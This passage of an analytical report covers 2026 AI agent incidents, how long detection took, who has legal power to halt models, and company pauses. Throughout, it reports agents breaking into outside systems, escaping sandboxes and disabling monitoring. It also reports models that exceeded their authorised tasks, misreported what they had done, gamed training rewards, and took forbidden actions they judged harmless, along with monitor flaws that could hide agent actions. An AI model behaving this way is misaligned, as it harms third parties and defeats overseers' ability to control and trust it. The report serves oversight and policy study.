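Both reports appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI told the agents to use only one particular weakness in each exercise and said that any other approach would fail.

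### Delays in other agent cases

OpenAI responded faster in the training run of 20 September, when an agent got around its internet restrictions. A person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, whereas in July the company took more than eight days to get a useful alert. Stopping the run still took about two and a half hours. If this one case is typical, people's decisions now account for more of the delay than detection does.

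People outside the developer may learn of an incident much later than the developer does. An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal happened on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government reportedly heard of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That is how long the government went without a warning, not the time the developer took to detect the problem. Until a system's owner knows about an intrusion, it can't check its records, replace passwords or warn the people affected. Its old logs may also be gone by the time it hears.

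A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia reportedly went undetected for 72 days. The police might act on a false accusation the same day, so even a monitor that reviewed every conversation within a week could be too late. To prevent this kind of harm reliably, a developer would have to hold such messages until someone approved them.

### Two cases of human misuse

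Developers can also detect misuse by people and still fail to prevent the harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the group's accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

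In this case the developer, Anthropic, detected the misuse and acted first. It could see the requests and control the accounts, so it did not have to wait for a victim to complain. But some break-ins had already succeeded by the time it acted, and closing the accounts could not recover stolen information. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic did.

Early detection alone did not prevent the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence, and the company had banned it. Staff discussed telling the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided against it because it did not see a credible and imminent plan to hurt people, which was its threshold for a referral. It contacted the police after the shooting, and the press reported the earlier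 ban later that month.

OpenAI had therefore detected a possible danger about eight months before the shooting and banned the shooter's account. The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, since OpenAI later found a second account. The police could have investigated the threat outside ChatGPT, but OpenAI had not told them about it. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, and referring every user who writes about violence would also report many harmless people, including novelists. Still, OpenAI's threshold for referral required evidence of an imminent attack, which a company that sees only someone's chats will rarely have.

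### Detection times compared

The table lists the cases whose dates are clear enough to compare. OpenAI and Hugging Face have separate rows for the July attack because they discovered it independently and at different times.

| Case | Start | Detection | Detector | First effective action | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | 27 June in part; full extent on 5 July | OpenAI's security monitoring and responders | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | August 2026 |
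| Attack on Hugging Face, seen by Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face cut network access on 13 July | 16 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen by OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | Related alert on 19 July; link found on 20 July | OpenAI's security monitoring, then Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after the attack was over | 21 July |
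| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | Same day | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours | Late September 2026 |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Before mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic closed accounts over ten days | November 2025 |
| Tumbler Ridge | Account flagged in June 2025; shooting on 10 February 2026 | June 2025 | OpenAI's monitoring and staff | None that prevented the shooting | February 2026 |

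Only people who controlled an affected system or account could stop anything directly. In the July attack, Hugging Face could close its own network but had no way to switch off the agents. OpenAI could have switched them off, but did not know it needed to. If Hugging Face had identified OpenAI as the agents' owner on 13 July, a phone call might have prevented the break-in to OpenAI's own systems six days later.

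### Why known cases are a biased sample

These cases don't show how long detection usually takes. An incident enters the record only after somebody finds it, so the slowest detections are the most likely to be missing. Suppose one incident happens every day for 100 days, and people discover half of them after two days and the other half after 200 days. At the end of the 100 days, the known cases will have an average detection time of two days, but the true average is 101. When the slow half starts to appear later, detection will seem to be getting worse.

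After the July attack, OpenAI searched its old logs and found more cases in which its agents had used other people's accounts. The long delays in detecting these cases came to light because the company looked for them, so a developer that never searches its records could appear to have a better history than one that does.

The cases that get discovered also tend to be conspicuous. OpenAI's agents scanned a network and overloaded a server, and they attacked a company with its own security team. A single agent that quietly read a few files at a small business might never have set off an alert. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

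The known cases also leave out prevented harm, because when a filter blocks a request or an engineer stops a run early, there is usually no victim and no public report. Often nobody can tell whether harm would have followed, since the user may only have been curious or the agent may have failed anyway. Leaving out prevented harm makes monitoring look less effective than it is, while leaving out undiscovered incidents makes it look more effective, and nobody knows which error is larger.

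Incident counts help only a little in comparing developers, because a developer with more recorded cases may have worse agents, better monitoring or a greater willingness to publish. OpenAI has the most detailed public record, but Anthropic's models have also breached outside systems during tests, and Google's Gemini was involved in breaches in May 2026. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

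A count of incidents is more useful when reported with the number of runs. UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, which gives some idea of how common the behaviour was under those conditions. Developers could produce similar figures by having people review a random sample of their agents' runs, including those that triggered no alert. If reviewers found one serious case in 10,000 unflagged runs, a company with ten million such runs could expect its monitors to have missed roughly a thousand serious cases, though an estimate based on one case would be very rough.

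METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It says these researchers should be able to analyse the training data and run the models involved. Such access could conflict with containment. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had led it. This was a sensible precaution, but it also makes it harder to test why the model behaved as it did.

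## Who has the power to order a stop

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but no American official had clear legal power to make it do so. Since then, governments and companies have made promises, issued orders, proposed bills and filed lawsuits. Five questions help compare these measures: whether the measure is compulsory, what the overseer may see, whether the overseer may forbid or halt anything, how fast it can do so, and what a developer risks by disobeying.

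### Promises that developers can rewrite

The developers' own safety frameworks contain the oldest written commitments to stop. Sixteen companies made a general promise in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more concrete and committed the company to halting further development if a model reached the "Critical" level before OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. But the framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

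Anthropic originally promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Under the policy it rewrote in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the promise now lapses in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

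Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state can fine them if they don't. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce only the current version, which may contain weaker commitments than earlier ones.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker in law, because the six companies signed it voluntarily and nobody can take them to court for breaking it. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

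In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. The July attack began at this stage, which reviews before release miss. The guidance is also voluntary, although a court might one day use it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

### What federal officials can do now

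CAISI can neither compel a developer to submit a model nor block its release. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep evaluations voluntary, with a process for developers who want to sign agreements.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), extended the voluntary approach. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

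Under the text published in the Federal Register, this section of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials who find something alarming during the 30 days can therefore only try to persuade the developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless treats the order as more than symbolic, because it sets up classified tests under the NSA and a review period managed by the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. A later law could make the same tests and review compulsory.

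On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed permission before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Commerce eased the restriction on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

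The letter worked within hours, but its legal basis is doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds that Commerce gave. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence service of a country such as China or Russia. Neither had ever supported a worldwide restriction covering every foreigner.

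Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although the model stays on servers in the United States. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

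Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. They also poorly suit the danger that the July attack revealed, because if American staff run a dangerous model inside an American company, there may be no export for Commerce to control.

### An emergency brake and a review before release

Two bills in Congress would create a clearer power to stop a model. One would let an official halt a model that presents an imminent danger, and the other would require developers to wait for a review before release.

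The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argue that the bill focuses on the largest developers and spares the rest.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. All their developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of it, and alert law enforcement within 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face the strictest rules. Each would have to hire a government-licensed independent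 verification organisation to assess its precautions and report at least every six months.

Such an organisation would have a right to the access that embedded evaluators now negotiate. OpenAI, for example, currently chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to. A developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to systems and staff where the assessment reasonably needed them, including for models it uses only internally. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that wrongly refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

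The verification organisation could not halt anything itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The bill sets no deadline for the secretary's decision.

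A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer and before completing a technical assessment. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both took the full time allowed, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A secretary who missed that deadline could not repeat the provisional order on the same facts, so the developer could start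 the model again. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

The bill's procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use another letter like the one to Anthropic for that purpose.

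It is uncertain whether the bill would have made a difference in July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If the 72 hours had started then, its report to Washington would have been due on 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents. If the 27 June alert about agents scanning OpenAI's network counted as a "loss of control", the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear which deadline would have applied. Even with the earlier report, the secretary might have struggled to show that the agents threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

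Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the second bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and before deploying substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

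The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

The rule on late reviews protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it also weakens the public's protection when the agency is busiest. If developers submitted 15 models in two months and the NSA had enough staff to review only ten, five could reach the public without a completed review, and nothing would ensure that those five were the least dangerous.

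The review would also have missed the main model behind the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it and the NSA would have had no release to hold up. The FRONTIER Act's most important advantage over Gottheimer's bill is that it covers internal use. Under Gottheimer's bill, however, the government would examine a model without first having to suspect an imminent catastrophe.

A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that developers would have to maintain working methods of suspending their systems. That duty would address a weakness, since OpenAI took ten days in July to find and shut down the last version of the models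 behind the attack.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that fail to pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may change what the bills contain as well as their chances of passing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

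The two versions differ most in how they treat the states. Obernolte's text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. Trahan's would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

### Europe can recall a model, while American states mostly collect reports

The European Union already has a general power to take a frontier model off the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,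 whichever is higher.

The AI Act sets no fixed timetable for a recall. The Commission may start with talks, and an evaluation takes time, so a recall suits a dangerous product better than an agent that is already attacking someone. The recall power applies to models on the European market, and it is much less clear that it covers a model that a developer uses only inside its offices in California.

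American state laws mainly create duties to report. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours.

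Neither law gives a state official the power to halt a model. Reports can still help prevent harm, because an official who learns of one incident can warn other companies and ask a court to act. But a developer that reports on time has met its duty even if it keeps the model running.

The auditing laws have the same limit. California's two laws of September 2026, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, could make it harder for a company to hide bad practice or choose an unqualified auditor. But an auditor who finds a serious failing will still need the company's management, a regulator or a judge to act on it.

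### California's suit and the federal inquiry

States can also use laws written long before frontier AI. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI tested these models in a flawed environment.

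One of the suit's two main claims is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. The other is that the company broke a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly because its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

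OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The complaint about being singled out is a weak defence, since a problem that other companies share can still endanger the public. The safeguards are a better defence, because a judge may see less need for an order if OpenAI has already fixed the problem.

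Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The office served an investigative subpoena in September. A lawsuit gives the state further ways to obtain records and question witnesses under oath, which could reveal more about management's decisions than the outside investigation in August did.

This route is slow. Bonta filed the suit 126 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, and a judgment could take years. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if the state convinces a judge that the danger is urgent. The suit may also lead developers to publish less, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Compulsory reporting would reduce that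 incentive, since a company could no longer avoid the risk by staying silent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but an inquiry doesn't stop a company from running a model. To stop it, the commission would have to win an order in its own proceedings or go to court.

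### The five answers side by side

| Instrument | Compulsory? | What the overseer may see | Power to forbid or halt | Speed | If the developer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Only through laws such as SB 53 | What the developer shares | The developer's own management | The developer decides | Bad publicity; a fine in California |
| White House accord | No | What the developer and its auditor agree | None | No deadline | No legal penalty |
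| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No | Nothing by right | None | No deadline | No legal penalty |
| CAISI agreements | No | Models that developers provide | None | No deadline | No legal penalty |
| Executive order of 2 June | No | Covered models, with consent | None | Up to 30 days of access | No legal penalty |
| Export-control letter | Yes, if lawful | Licence applications | Can forbid foreigners' access without a licence | Hours | Civil and criminal penalties |
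| EU AI Act | Yes | Documents and the model itself | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | No fixed deadline | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | None | Reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Frameworks and incident reports | None | Reports in 72 hours | Financial penalties |
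| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Would be | Nearly everything an assessment needs, at the largest developers | Suspension of development, release or internal use | At once after an order; no deadline for issuing one | Up to $10 million a day; prison |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Would be | Models, training information and test results | Release waits for the review | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Unclear |
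| California's suit | Once a judge rules | Evidence from subpoenas and court proceedings | A judge can order changes | Months or years | Contempt of court |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, for requests for evidence | Documents and testimony | Only after further proceedings | Months or years | A court can enforce the request |

Even the fastest legal order would usually come too late to interrupt an agent mid-attack. OpenAI's own staff needed two and a half hours to stop a training run in September, and they didn't have to prepare a written finding or serve it on anyone. Governments can realistically halt dangers that last for days or longer, such as a model on sale or a training run that keeps causing incidents. For anything faster, the law would have to require developers to stop the activity themselves under rules set in advance.

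### The argument over mandatory review

Supporters of binding rules say that voluntary arrangements have already failed. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to House leaders that voluntary self-reporting and internal evaluation were not enough. They noted that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion at Hugging Face for a week. This supports outside checks on monitoring more than it supports compulsory reporting, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

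Competition is a stronger reason for a rule that binds every company. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slower development in September, yet each has reason to fear that the others will continue if it stops. Anthropic states this fear explicitly in its new pause policy. A binding rule would let a company stop without falling behind the others. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

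Trump rejects this reasoning. He called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and WLRN quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said only that Congress can't rush AI legislation. Some of the more detailed objections deserve more weight.

Holding back a model for two months deprives harmless users of it, including some who protect other people. Hugging Face, for example, relied on a capable AI model to analyse the July attack quickly. Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*), and its deadlines do limit the delay. Governments can also reduce the harm to defenders by letting hospitals, banks and security companies use a model during the review,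 much as the June order envisages for trusted partners.

Weak measurement is a more serious problem. If a law had banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal or illegal depending on how METR counted its cheating. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June letter, saying it believed the government had acted because of one narrow jailbreak and arguing that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors are to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody can measure either with much confidence.

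Because of these difficulties, evaluators couldn't provide proof of safety if a licence required it. An emergency order would need only a demonstrated danger, but it would leave every undiscovered danger in place.

Officials with the power to stop models could also use it to punish companies they dislike or to help a company's rivals. The June letter gave Anthropic no reasons, so the company had nothing to rebut. Reddie reports that the warning behind the letter came from a researcher at Amazon, which builds its own models, and was passed on by Amazon's chief executive. The warning may have been entirely justified, but a fair procedure would have let Anthropic see and contest the evidence.

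The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection here by requiring the secretary to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days and justify the order at a hearing. But one political appointee would make the decision, and a court could suspend a provisional order only if the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. Losing its main product for 45 days could badly damage a company even if the government later failed to justify the order. Congress could add protection without delaying the stop by letting a judge review provisional orders within days while they remained in force.

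A lack of staff and money for testing would limit what any of these laws could achieve. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government review, but the government's own testing institute has been short of money. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write rules for verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one within a year of the first suitable licence. If officials used the full 180 days, this duty might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law. The secretary's emergency power has no such waiting period, so for a while the government could order a stop without the assessments meant to inform that decision.

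American companies already face the risk of a sudden government order, even without mandatory review. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's models without a law written for the purpose, a published standard, a time limit or a hearing. A statute could give officials firmer authority and specify when that authority ends.

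## When a finding changed what a company did

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models, halted training and shut down tests after learning something worrying about their own systems. The US government ordered one of these stops. The companies chose the others and decided when to start again.

### Limited and cancelled releases

In early April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. No law required it to withhold the model. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model for defence, and by June more than 150 had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

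The restriction gave defenders some time, though probably not much. In May, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 finished UK AISI's simulated network attack as often as Mythos Preview had in April. GPT-5.5's safeguards would have kept ordinary users from using some of this ability, but other developers were only a month or two behind.

Anthropic ended the restriction by building stronger safeguards, not by deciding that the danger had passed. On 9 June it launched two versions of a newer model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked many harmless requests as a safety margin. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work.

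OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one evaluation, Astra was supposed to exploit known flaws in browser software and also found and used two unknown ones. In another, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

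OpenAI had a duty to follow its own framework, which requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached that level and whether the safeguards were good enough. It released Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned for later.

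OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal testing the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

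The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement may be related to the problem. In July, OpenAI had described a persistent model that often looked for ways around its sandbox (the closed environment it works in), while earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The cancellation therefore made customers wait two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October the earlier one would have been released. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is also rated Critical for hacking. Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development.

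### The government's suspension of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. The Commerce Department's letter arrived when the model had been on sale for three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

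The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them from other users, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June, and the public regained access on 1 July.

Anthropic tried the same requests on other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could still get from other models whatever the suspension denied them. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the suspension to end, but it also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

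Before launch, the government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A much narrower finding then led to the suspension because it reached officials who were willing to issue an order.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the department lifted the controls. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests, which will probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defence, as CyberScoop noted. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official responsible for export controls, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by the site that such cases showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

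### Anthropic's halts in training and testing

Some of Anthropic's interventions came before any known break-in. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model wrote notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and added disclaimer after disclaimer to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier saved version, changed the training exercises and resumed training.

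By spring, staff were producing exercises faster than they could check them. Anthropic froze changes to the exercises for about a month from April. It found faults in more than 10% of those in use, and returned the faulty ones to use only after they were repaired.

Anthropic later tested the effects of faulty training exercises by training a model on 80 that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

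The experiment included a comparison, so it is unusually good evidence that repairing exercises can prevent harm. The size of the benefit in practice is uncertain. All 80 exercises in the experiment were faulty, but Anthropic had flagged only a little over a tenth of the exercises in real use, so the real clean-up probably made a smaller difference.

Anthropic's models were breaking into real systems in April, during hacking tests run with the evaluation company Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic discovered this only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which models had breached a total of three organisations.

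In four runs of the worst case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. It responded quickly to the finding, but the earliest break-ins had happened about three months before. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added a test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model looks for a forbidden one.

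The internal tests resumed first, with a filter that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Anthropic says in its post that external tests have also resumed, under new rules for partners. Gizmodo reported that the post gave no date for their return, so it is unclear how long they were halted. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. Most were running again by 31 August, but some were still waiting for a manual review or a better filter.

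### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were on hold for longer. OpenAI said the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research.

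The September pause was broader. After a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September, OpenAI halted that run and all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and cut off internet access for the models in training. It says the agents found no easy route to the internet that they could have hidden from its monitors.

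No outsider confirmed that it was safe for OpenAI to resume frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

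### Findings that stopped nothing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, although METR had been unable to measure the model's abilities robustly. METR had still judged Sol to be below the Critical threshold, so OpenAI did not override a warning, but the uncertainty did not delay the release either. According to DW, the earlier delay came after the government asked OpenAI to limit access to vetted partners.

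The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the release, and a small share of the agents ran on Sol. Delaying the public version would not have prevented the attack, because those agents ran inside OpenAI with their filters off. Staff let the evaluation continue after the internal alert of 27 June, and stopping it then might have prevented the attack.

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of release despite a worrying result. OpenAI knew before launch that the model sometimes attacked forbidden targets in UK AISI's simulation. According to Eastern Eye, Astra sometimes identified an action as out of bounds but took it anyway because it judged the action harmless. OpenAI also knew that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

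But OpenAI's own test, based on the hardest exercises from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, gave a reassuring result. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests according to *Path to Astra*, or 48% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later. OpenAI released Astra, relying on such results and on its added safeguards and monitoring.

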